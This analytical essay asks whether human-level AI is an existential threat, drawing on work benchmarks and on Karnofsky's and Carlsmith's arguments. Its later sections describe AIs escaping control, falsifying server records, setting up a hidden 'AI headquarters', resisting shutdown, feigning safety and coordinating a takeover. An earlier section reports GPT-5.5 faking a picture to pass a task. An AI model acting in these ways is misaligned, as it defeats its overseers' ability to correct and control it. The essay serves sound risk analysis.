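# Human-Level AI as an Existential Threat, and When Large-Scale Risks Become Serious

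## What "matching humans at work" and "existential threat" mean, and how far AI has come

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do any paid task a person could do from a computer, at least as well as that person. Several companies have said they intend to build it, or something close to it. Some researchers argue that such AI would by itself endanger humanity's survival or control over its future. Others think the danger begins only with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Other researchers expect serious harm from systems that still fail at much ordinary office work. Some critics doubt that ability is the right thing to measure.

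People often treat two questions as one. The first is whether human parity, the point at which AI does some stated set of tasks as well as people do, is dangerous. The second is whether serious harm could come before parity or only after it. Answering one does not answer the other. Parity could be dangerous even if a narrower system had already done great damage years before. It could also be fairly safe, with the danger arising at some higher level of capability.

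In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the policy research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a system well short of general intelligence might still pose significant risks in cybersecurity, biological research or persuasion, so harm could come before AI matches humans at work. They also say that a system might do many kinds of cognitive work well without setting and pursuing goals of its own. They treat that sort of autonomy as a source of safety concerns, so AI could match humans at work without posing that particular danger, though it might still pose others.

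### The economic milestone

AI that matches humans at work is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but the term has no agreed definition. *AGI*, a briefing by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, quotes the best-known definition, from OpenAI's 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter does not specify whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages. It also does not specify which tasks qualify, a gap that Sarma and colleagues also note. It does require autonomy, so a chatbot that needs a person to guide it through every step would presumably not qualify, however good its answers were.

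Surveys of AI researchers tend to ask about high-level machine intelligence instead. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's 2016 version defines this as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as an ordinary person. More recent surveys define the term more strictly, as machines that outperform people at every task. Machines could meet the first definition many years before the second, since the last few tasks may be by far the hardest. An even stricter standard, which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt introduced in 2024, requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive work.

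The definitions also differ on physical work. Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions" does not exclude physical jobs such as plumbing or surgery. The charter doesn't exclude them either, though its "most" might let a system qualify without doing any physical work, if enough of the economy's valuable work is done on a computer. METR avoids this ambiguity by counting only non-physical work. It also requires, unlike the others, that the AI handle complex projects that last for months.

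Definitions based on ability tend to ignore cost. The charter does not mention it, and Greenblatt's standard assumes adequate resources. Yet an AI that did an accountant's job for ten times the salary would meet such a definition and change very little. Definitions based on economic effects avoid this problem. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed on one that requires $100 billion in profits, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has proposed economic growth of 10% a year. Neither can happen unless the AI is cheap enough for people to buy a lot of it.

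Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This definition doesn't depend on what share of tasks the AI can do. A system that automated only scientific research might qualify, while a system that could do every office job might not, if it cost too much or firms were slow to adopt it.

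Forecasts can differ by decades depending on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. For the full automation of labor, which Sarma and colleagues take to require deployment as well as ability, the median was 2116. The survey predates most of the progress described below, so the dates themselves deserve little weight now, but the 69-year gap between them still shows why it matters what a forecaster means by "AGI".

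### What makes a catastrophe existential

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The second kind is a form of disempowerment, in which people lose the ability to decide what happens to them, whether or not anyone dies. It is a takeover if AI systems bring it about by acting against people's wishes, but it can also happen without a struggle. METR describes loss of control as a range, from AI systems actively undermining human control to people passively giving up their oversight.

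Disempowerment counts as existential only if it is permanent and affects all of humanity. A country under foreign occupation loses most of its say over its own affairs, but occupations end, and the rest of the world carries on. People fear that AI could lead to an arrangement nobody could later reverse, because the systems in charge would be able to prevent it.

Public discussion often mentions only the first kind, extinction. In 2023 many leading AI scientists and company executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who thinks AI will never kill everyone can reject that statement and still believe that humanity may permanently lose control of its future.

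Both kinds differ from harm that is enormous but recoverable. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's people or more, but the population eventually recovered. A cyberattack that cut power to a continent for a month, or an engineered disease that killed tens of millions, would be among the worst events in history without being existential in this sense. Some companies and laws quantify such harm in deaths or dollars, at levels far below extinction.

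Proof that an AI model can help make a weapon or break into a power company is good evidence that large harm is possible, but much weaker evidence about extinction, which would also require the harm to reach everyone and defeat every attempt at recovery. METR's briefing lists biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control among the risks of AGI, and adds that all of them could emerge to a lesser degree from systems that fall short of it. It is therefore easier to conclude that serious harm could come before parity than that extinction could, and an argument for the first is not automatically an argument for the second.

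### GDPval: office work against professionals

In September 2025, OpenAI published *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a fairly direct test of whether AI matches humans at work. *GDPval* covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output and, within each sector, the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wage bills. Workers in these 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks involved no physical work, so the list in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) includes registered nurses and private detectives as well as lawyers and software developers.

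Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task is a request, usually with reference files, for a finished product such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a nursing care plan. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and the longest take several weeks.

Other professionals from the same occupation graded the work for a sample of 220 tasks. A grader read the request and ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work, one of them by a human expert. Each comparison took over an hour. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Any two graders agreed 71% of the time.

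The best of the seven models in that first round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of the tasks. Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, reached 74%, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT‑5.5 in April.

The score counts ties in the model's favor, so a model as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If each won equally often and they tied on a share *t* of the comparisons, the model would score (1 + *t*)/2. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. With that many ties, parity would be 57%. So on these tasks, with these graders, the models that OpenAI tested in September 2025 fell short of parity, and a model released that December was well past it.

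The tasks cover only some well-defined parts of professional work, though. Patwardhan and colleagues left out physical work and work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, a company's own software or communication with other people. For example, the test includes writing a registered nurse's care plan but not caring for the patient. The model gets everything it needs at the start and has one attempt, whereas a lawyer may first have to talk to the client to find out whether a brief is the right document to write. Performance dropped in an experiment where the requests gave less context. A win rate also gives no extra weight to disastrous mistakes, so a report that loses narrowly on formatting counts the same as one that would have ruined the client.

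OpenAI also found that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than the experts. These figures count only computing time and fees, not the human work of checking the output, so they overstate the savings by an amount that depends on how much the model can be trusted.

### The Remote Labor Index: freelance projects

A second test, published a month later, gave a very different impression. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement, built the Remote Labor Index with the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the researchers collected 550 finished jobs from 358 freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork and kept 240 that were complete and of professional quality. Clients had paid $143,991 for those 240. The median project took its freelancer 11.5 hours, and a few very long ones raised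 the average to 28.9.

GDPval contains few commissions like these. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn in 3D with a different cut of stone, plus photorealistic pictures of it in two colors of gold. Another supplied a voice recording and asked for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. For each project, three trained evaluators compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. They agree about 94% of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

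When the index launched in October 2025, the best system, an AI agent named Manus, scored 2.5%. Evaluators judged much of the failed work amateurish, and over a third of the failures were incomplete, with missing files or videos that ended early. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave a slightly higher figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, based on the 218 projects evaluators had graded before the US government restricted access to the model. The lower figure probably reflects later grading of the remaining projects.

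Some of the rise from 2.5% comes from better test conditions rather than better models. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, pointed out that the first round gave each system one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July the systems had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticized each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to use. But Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time limit and more software than the first entrants and scored only about 4%, so most of the later increase looks like real improvement in the models. That improvement has probably continued, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since July.

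The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. Its designers calibrated the judge on older models, where it agreed with people. On newer models, it was too lenient, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the human figure. One project asked for a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made a crude, misshapen 3D model and faked the picture with an image generator. To catch that, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, a kind of task AI agents are still bad at. For this reason, any score an AI grader gives to AI work should be treated with some suspicion.

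### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5.5 took both tests. It equaled or beat professionals on 84.9% of GDPval's tasks and on 6.3% of the freelance projects.

The gap between the GDPval and index results is only partly a matter of neat, self-contained exercises versus whole, messy projects. The index uses real freelance jobs, while experts devised GDPval's tasks for the test, but Brand and Burnham observe that both give the AI all the information it needs and nothing else. In both, the AI works from one fixed set of instructions and can't ask the client questions. To explain the gap, Brand and Burnham point to the length of the index's projects and the form of the output. GDPval's tasks mostly call for documents and spreadsheets, while the index's projects mostly call for things to look at or listen to, because its designers chose work that people could evaluate by eye or ear.

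Length now looks like the weaker of these two explanations. When the Center for AI Safety sorted the projects by how long they had taken a person, the models did no worse on the long ones, and perhaps slightly better. APEX-Agents, a third test in Brand and Burnham's review, provides similar evidence. Its problems in banking, consulting and corporate law take an expert only about two hours, yet the top score in February 2026 was 30%, far below GDPval's 74% for seven-hour tasks. The comparison is rough, because the designers of APEX-Agents bury the useful files among irrelevant ones and selected problems that models find hard. Still, across the range of remote work, the number of hours a job takes a person seems to be a poor guide to whether an AI can do it.

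Even a perfect score on either test would not settle whether AI matches humans at work. Both tests leave out work that consists of dealing with people, and neither places tasks inside a company with its own policies, history and unfinished work. Brand and Burnham expect systems with high scores to change jobs more than eliminate them, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking. That is a reasonable reading of the current tests, but it is little guide to what later, broader systems will do.

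### An uneven set of abilities

The contrast is sharper in mathematics. During the months when GPT-5.5 was failing more than nine out of ten freelance projects, an internal version of it found a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network must be to guarantee some kind of order in it. Lean, a program that checks each logical step of a proof, confirmed the result.

Its successors have gone further. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, includes two new results on the gaps between prime numbers. The twin prime conjecture, one of the most famous problems in number theory, holds that infinitely many pairs of primes are 2 apart. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs are within 246 of each other. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this bound to 240, and Astra helped lower it to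 186. Astra also improved a term, unchanged for more than 80 years, in a formula for unusually large gaps.

Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematical problems. According to the same announcement, it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of routine business workflows. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs its own evaluations, measured 69% on its version of AutomationBench, so the score depends heavily on the setup. On both measurements, Astra, which had advanced a famous problem about primes, was less reliable at office procedures than at advanced mathematics. Part of the reason may be that a computer can check a proof, which makes it easy to generate practice and correct mistakes, whereas even a good AI judge cannot yet tell a sound 3D model from a faked picture of one.

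Progress is also uneven. Artificial Analysis runs an adapted version of GDPval that compares models with each other and gives them Elo ratings, as in chess. Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, possibly because it took far fewer steps on the tasks. On another of the firm's tests, with projects that span several weeks and thousands of files, Astra scored about 90 points above Sol. Weak spots can also shrink sharply within one generation. On a test of reading string-quartet scores, OpenAI reports 0.19 out of 1 for Sol and 0.84 for Astra.

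Psychologists' measures of general ability show a similar pattern. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divided human cognition into ten areas and adapted standard tests for each, using a well-educated adult as the benchmark. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27% on this scale and GPT-5 scored 57%, with severe deficits in basic abilities such as long-term memory. A model at 57% is far above most adults in some respects and close to helpless in others, so it is very different from a person with 57% of an adult's abilities.

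AI therefore reaches human parity at different times for different sets of tasks. It has already done so for well-specified reports and briefs, but had not for freelance animation and 3D design by July 2026. Neither test shows whether it has done so for work that depends on long dealings with other people. The abilities that would let an AI system do catastrophic harm are another set, and there is no particular reason to expect them to arrive last.

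## Could a large population of human-level AIs overpower humanity? Karnofsky's argument

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI could defeat humanity without being smarter than people, because there could be so many copies of it. He imagines a human-level AI system, each copy of which has roughly the skills of a well-paid scientist or software engineer. Running a copy costs very little compared with developing the system, so a company that had built one could soon run hundreds of millions of copies. By "defeat" Karnofsky means that everyone could be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", which would be an existential catastrophe if it lasted.

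Nick Bostrom's older argument, from his book *Superintelligence*, depends on far more capable AI. Bostrom imagines a system with "cognitive superpowers" that improves its own design, hacks into software across the world, manipulates people, makes a fortune, and invents weapons that are cheap to build and stronger than any army. It also plans well enough to avoid attempting anything that people might notice and stop. A skeptic can reply that nobody knows whether such powers are possible. Karnofsky's argument mostly avoids this objection, because skilled people already write software, trade shares, find security holes and bribe officials. The two arguments eventually converge, because millions of copies that work faster than people and pool what they learn would arguably amount to a superintelligence.

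Karnofsky sets motives aside and supposes that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He asks only whether the AIs would win. If they would, he thinks that is enough to justify worry, because very few things could end civilization even if they tried. It has survived world wars and thousands of years of natural disasters.

### Counting the copies

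Karnofsky estimates the number of copies by asking what else a developer could do with the computing power that it used for training. The unit is the operation, a single step of arithmetic:

copies running for a year = training operations ÷ (operations per second to run one copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky assumes that training the system takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. Both figures come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing power AI would need. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so one copy would use 3.15 × 10²¹ operations a year, and the computing power used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. This is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population of 5 billion.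 These figures are for human-level AI arriving fairly early, around 2036. Cotra's central estimates would give a larger population.

Developers now produce capable models with much smaller training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says most of the Claude models released this year used at most 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The largest may have used more, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. If a model trained with 10²⁶ operations reached human level and still took 10¹⁴ per second to run, the same division would give about 30,000 copies. That is a smaller workforce than Google's, and people don't generally worry that Google's employees could conquer the world.

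### How many AI workers a company could run

The drop from 300 million to 30,000 mostly shows that the size of a training run is a poor guide to how many copies a company can run. Training occupies some of a company's chips for a limited time. Afterwards the company still has those chips, plus the others it uses for experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI used around 10²⁵ operations a day just to run its models for users. At that rate, OpenAI would use 10²⁶ operations in ten days.

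A better question is how many copies a company's whole stock of chips could run at once. At the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI could use about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the low precision suited to running models, and Epoch AI assumes that companies achieve between 5% and 30% of that maximum in practice. One H100 could therefore run between one and six copies at Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second each, and OpenAI's whole stock could run between 2 million and 10 million.

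Epoch AI reached a similar number without relying on the brain. Language models read and write text in tokens, each about as long as a short word, and GPT-5 was producing around 19 trillion of them a day. If a GPT-5 token is equivalent to a token of human thought, that output equals the thinking of 80 million people working eight-hour days. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to finish a software task that takes a person an hour, which suggests only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and settled on 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. These estimates cover only the tasks that AI can already do.

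The software tasks also provide a check on Karnofsky's guess about how much computation a human-level AI would need. Based on Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 used between 3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations for each second of human work it replaced. Karnofsky's guess of 10¹⁴ is near the high end of that range, so his method may underestimate how many copies could run.

The 2025 estimates are already out of date. Jason Li of Epoch AI found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown nearly twice as fast as its raw computing power. If OpenAI kept pace with that growth, its 7 million AI workers would have become about 30 million by autumn 2026. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reports in *OpenAI和Anthropic拥有的AI劳动力，将超过全人类* ("OpenAI and Anthropic's AI workforce will exceed all of humanity") that Dylan Patel, founder of the research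 firm SemiAnalysis, puts the current number of AI workers at 10 million and expects a billion within three years.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, looked at all the AI chips that manufacturers worldwide could produce from 2025 through 2027. Running today's best models nonstop, those chips could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figure is 8 billion. But Li and Bye count hours, and an hour of an AI agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

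If a company reached human-level AI today, it would probably start with something like 10 million to 30 million workers. That is a tenth or less of Karnofsky's figure, and well under 1% of the world's working-age population. At the pace given in Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, a company that kept its share of capacity would reach 300 million in two to three years. Karnofsky expects the first population to grow in any case, as the AIs earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each one. But they would need people's consent or a way to avoid notice while they did this.

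### Can AIs without bodies win?

Karnofsky argues that AIs could get people and machines to do the physical things software can't, such as holding territory or repairing a power line. They could make money by trading or research and use it to hire human allies. They could also blackmail people and operate robots and weapons remotely. He expects that by then firms and armies will already have connected many AIs to such equipment. He compares the AIs to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. He thinks anyone who would worry about those people should also worry about the AIs.

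The comparison is persuasive about how much damage the AIs could do, but it leaves out their greatest weakness, which is that they depend on people. People make their chips, guard the buildings they run in and supply their electricity, whereas people on another planet would have their own food and power and be out of Earth's reach. To stay in control, the AIs would need enough robots to keep all of this going, or many people willing or forced to do it. It is therefore easier to imagine AIs of merely human ability taking over and keeping people alive to work than killing everyone.

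### Switching off the servers

People could try to exploit that weakness by turning the machines off, an objection Karnofsky answers at length in an appendix. In his main scenario, the AIs behave well for years while businesses and governments use them everywhere. Meanwhile, the AIs look for what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they can run servers and build equipment without being shut down. A human ally might rent one for them in return for valuable inventions, or a government might shelter them. Or the AIs might find security holes in their own company's servers and falsify the records so that the servers seem to be doing customers' work.

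The AIs at the headquarters then make money, recruit more people and develop weapons, until attacking the headquarters would be as dangerous as attacking a small but well-armed country. At that point AIs elsewhere join in. People can still shut those AIs down, but they would then lose the AIs they were relying on for defense.

Criminals already take some of these steps, such as renting servers under false names and breaking into corporate networks. Hiding a large population of AIs is much harder. Karnofsky suggests that one could fit into a relatively small space, perhaps underground, but the chips that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 needed 1.9 gigawatts, about as much as 1.5 million American homes. By his estimate of the computing power each copy needs, those chips would support at most about 10 million copies. A secret site with 10,000 H100s would run 10,000 to 60,000 copies and draw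 around 11 megawatts, little enough to pass for an ordinary data center. That many skilled hackers and weapons researchers could be extremely dangerous, but they would lack the advantage of numbers that Karnofsky's argument relies on in place of superior intelligence. Better chips and more efficient models would let a hidden site run more copies, though everyone else could run more too.

Most of the remaining AIs would be easy to locate. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies. A few firms could therefore turn off most of the world's AI in an emergency. It is less clear that they would do so in time. If banks, hospitals and power grids depended on AI by then, a shutdown over a false alarm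 would be a disaster, so the people in charge would want to be very sure before acting.

Karnofsky argues that keeping AIs scarce wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. If people restricted human-level AI to a small fraction of the world's chips, the rest would be what his colleague Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder", because an escaped AI could use them to run copies of itself. It could break into some servers, make a few copies, earn money and rent more servers, while looking from outside like a group of financial traders. This scenario can start with a single AI, but that AI would have to be good enough at hacking to escape, and people would have to respond too slowly to stop it from multiplying.

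### Would there be warning signs?

Karnofsky expects some warnings, such as individual AIs being caught lying, stealing or exploiting security flaws, but he doubts these would stop businesses from using AI. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which rebels avoid hopeless attacks on the government but very quickly start fighting once they see a chance of winning together.

People could change just as quickly, and they would have an advantage that governments facing a revolution lack, because almost nobody would gain if the other side won. The Covid-19 pandemic is a reason not to rely on this too much, since governments faced a common threat then too, and many were slow to act and competed for supplies.

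Early warnings may also stay out of public view. Anthropic admits in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public cannot currently see what happens inside AI developers. It has begun publishing figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. It also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. Without arrangements like these at every large developer, the first people to see a warning sign will often work for a company with a financial reason to dismiss it.

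### Would the AIs act together?

All of Karnofsky's replies depend on the AIs cooperating. Ten million AIs that can keep a secret for years and then strike at the same moment are more dangerous than ten million that each do their own work. Karnofsky assumes cooperation from the start and says little about how it would arise. A footnote suggests that the AIs could open email accounts and write to each other, but they would also need a common aim and some reason to trust each other, which are probably harder to achieve than communication.

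Karnofsky's assumption that the AIs would all be on one side matters most for the objection that rival AIs would keep each other in check. On this objection, many companies and governments will have AI, so if one group of AIs attacked, people could call on the others. Karnofsky grants that this is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about AI, but he thinks it fails against his own because "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." That is true if all the AIs are on one side, but his reply gives no reason to expect that they would be.

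Cooperation is most plausible among copies of a single model because they have had identical training. If one would join a revolt in a given situation, the others probably would too, so each could count on the rest without communicating, unlike human conspirators. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, points out that a company could copy whole teams that had already worked well together.

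But copies of one model don't necessarily share a goal. Two copies of the same AI lawyer, working for opposite sides in a lawsuit, would each try to beat the other. If a model has learned to pursue success at its own assignment, every copy has a different goal. Copies would unite only around a goal that doesn't depend on which copy has it, such as putting AIs like themselves in charge. A conspiracy of millions also fails if even a few members report it in time, and the copies' similarity helps developers predict whether they would. A developer can stage thousands of chances to join a plot, and if copies keep reporting it in these trials, the rest will probably do the same, unless they can tell a trial from the real thing.

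Cooperation between different companies' models is harder to explain. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the most computing power of the five developers it covered, but only 28% of their total. OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing power was smaller, because much of that power is outside the leading developers' control, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out. If only one company's AIs revolted, people could therefore have more AI labor on their side than against them, as well as the armies and the power stations. Karnofsky seems to recognize this, because he says the AIs' chances are especially good if the AIs that people were trying to use for help join the revolt.

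Other AIs might join the plot. Companies train their models by similar methods on much the same text, so the models could share the same faults. AIs with different aims could also make a deal, as countries with little in common have done in wartime. But each would have to trust the others to keep the deal after they had won, and people could make offers of their own. An AI that exposed the plot could ask for much more than immunity from punishment, and people would have strong reason to agree.

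The division between companies may not last, either. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's tripled, and Dylan Patel expects most AI labor to end up in two companies. If one model did most of the world's AI work, including monitoring other AIs, a single company's training mistake could put most AIs on the same side. Karnofsky's premise would then be much more plausible. On his argument, the danger from human-level AI depends heavily on the number of independent developers, which has little to do with how capable each copy is.

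Karnofsky's view that an ability to defeat everyone is alarming in itself also has a problem. The world's soldiers could overpower all civilians if they acted together, yet few people worry about that, because soldiers serve rival governments and have civilian families. AIs could be similarly divided, but they have no human families, so any loyalty to humans would have to come from their training.

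## Would AI systems try to take power? Carlsmith's six-step argument

Karnofsky asked only whether AIs could defeat humanity if they tried. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), his Open Philanthropy colleague Joseph Carlsmith asked whether they would try. Carlsmith split the argument for concern into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance that AI systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

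### Which systems the argument is about

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that have three properties, rather than with human parity. The first is advanced capability, meaning that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer a lot of power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. The second is planning, meaning that it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The third is strategic awareness, meaning that this model is accurate enough to represent what the system would gain from having power over people.

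A system could have all three and still be unable to make an animated advertisement for a tree-care company. An AI that did every office job as well as an ordinary employee might not qualify, because it wouldn't outperform the best humans at anything. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it chooses what to write to achieve some objective.

Carlsmith deliberately set the bar low, so some systems that meet it might not be very threatening. He says he has never heard of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts that one exists. If he's right, neither human parity nor any other level of ability separates safe systems from dangerous ones.

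Today's best models are at least close to his threshold. Besides its results on prime numbers, GPT-6 Astra has hacking ability that OpenAI puts in its highest risk category. Other models can pursue a single goal for more than a day without help.

### The six premises

Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the premises before it are true. The last column multiplies them together as the argument goes on.

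| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
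| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The second premise is open to doubt because useful AI may not have to plan. Collections of narrow, specialized programs might do most of the work instead. Carlsmith finds the third premise the hardest to think about. A system only has to be safe in the situations it actually meets, not in every imaginable one, and he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. But a system might pretend to be safer than it is, or be so profitable that a company uses it despite the risk.

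A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to react, which is one reason he puts the fourth premise at only 65%. The fifth is lower still because a trillion dollars of damage falls far short of ending human control; by one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion.

Carlsmith warns readers not to take the total too seriously. When he put in low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

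The first two premises look much more likely now than they did in 2021. If both are true, multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the other four gives about 10%. That may be too low on his own reasoning, because he allowed for up to 50 years of research into making such systems safe. If the systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers will have had far less time, and the third premise should be more likely than 40%.

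### Why an AI might want power

The argument depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give an agent a reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Suppose an AI's only goal is to cut a shipping company's fuel bill. With more computers it could compare more routes, and if someone switches it off, it can't cut the bill at all. It therefore has a reason to acquire more computers and stay switched on, even though it doesn't value either for its own sake and isn't hostile to people. Bostrom's list of such intermediate goals also includes preserving current goals, becoming more intelligent and developing better technology.

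A misaligned AI doesn't necessarily seek power. Carlsmith imagines one that runs an electrical grid and, because of a fault in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. That could be very harmful, but engineers would notice and correct it. Correcting it would be much harder if the AI also broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted being taken off the grid. Carlsmith thinks power-seeking is the most likely way for unintended AI behavior to become an existential catastrophe, because a system that seeks power works against the people trying to fix it.

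Carlsmith cites an OpenAI experiment as a simple example. Researchers trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. The researchers didn't reward either team for touching the objects, yet both learned to take control of them, and the hiders learned to lock away ramps the seekers could have used. This shows that an AI can learn to control resources in pursuit of a goal that doesn't mention them. It is weaker evidence about commercial AI, because the researchers had no reason to discourage the behavior, whereas companies try to train it out of their products.

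One objection is that plenty of intelligent people have no desire to rule anyone. Carlsmith replies that pursuing great power is a bad bet for most people because it takes enormous effort, usually fails, and is discouraged by law and conscience. Few people try to build a billion-dollar company, but almost everyone would accept a billion dollars if it took no effort or risk. An AI that could gain power with little effort or risk would be in a very different position from most humans.

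This reply makes the motive for seeking power depend on how easy power is to get. Carlsmith returned to the point in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), where he argues that the classic case for AI risk leans heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily, and in many different ways. Without that assumption, an AI has to weigh a rebellion against the alternative. If *p* is its chance of winning, and it cares only about outcomes, it would rebel only when

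*p* × (value of winning) + (1 − *p*) × (value of losing) > value of continuing to cooperate

Suppose an AI values winning at 100, losing at 0 and cooperating at 60. Trying to take power would then be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 60%. AIs of roughly human ability depend on people for chips and electricity, so their chances might be lower than that. A superintelligence might be almost certain to win, and then even a slight preference for winning over cooperating would be enough. So instrumental convergence is a weaker reason to fear human-level AI than superintelligence, unless the AI cares little about losing or gains very little from cooperating.

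Alexander Turner and others have tried to support instrumental convergence with mathematical theorems. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, raises five challenges to that approach. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on the theorems, because he treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false. Training might produce AIs that never consider seizing power, even when their objectives are faulty, but he finds it hard to see how this would work reliably. The AI would have to plan cleverly toward the wrong goal, understand that power would help, and consistently ignore that fact.

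### Does multiplying the steps hide the risk?

Some of Carlsmith's critics think his estimate is far too low. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, responded to a shorter version of the argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Its three premises are that the systems become feasible, that safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, and that the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives these premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares gives them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

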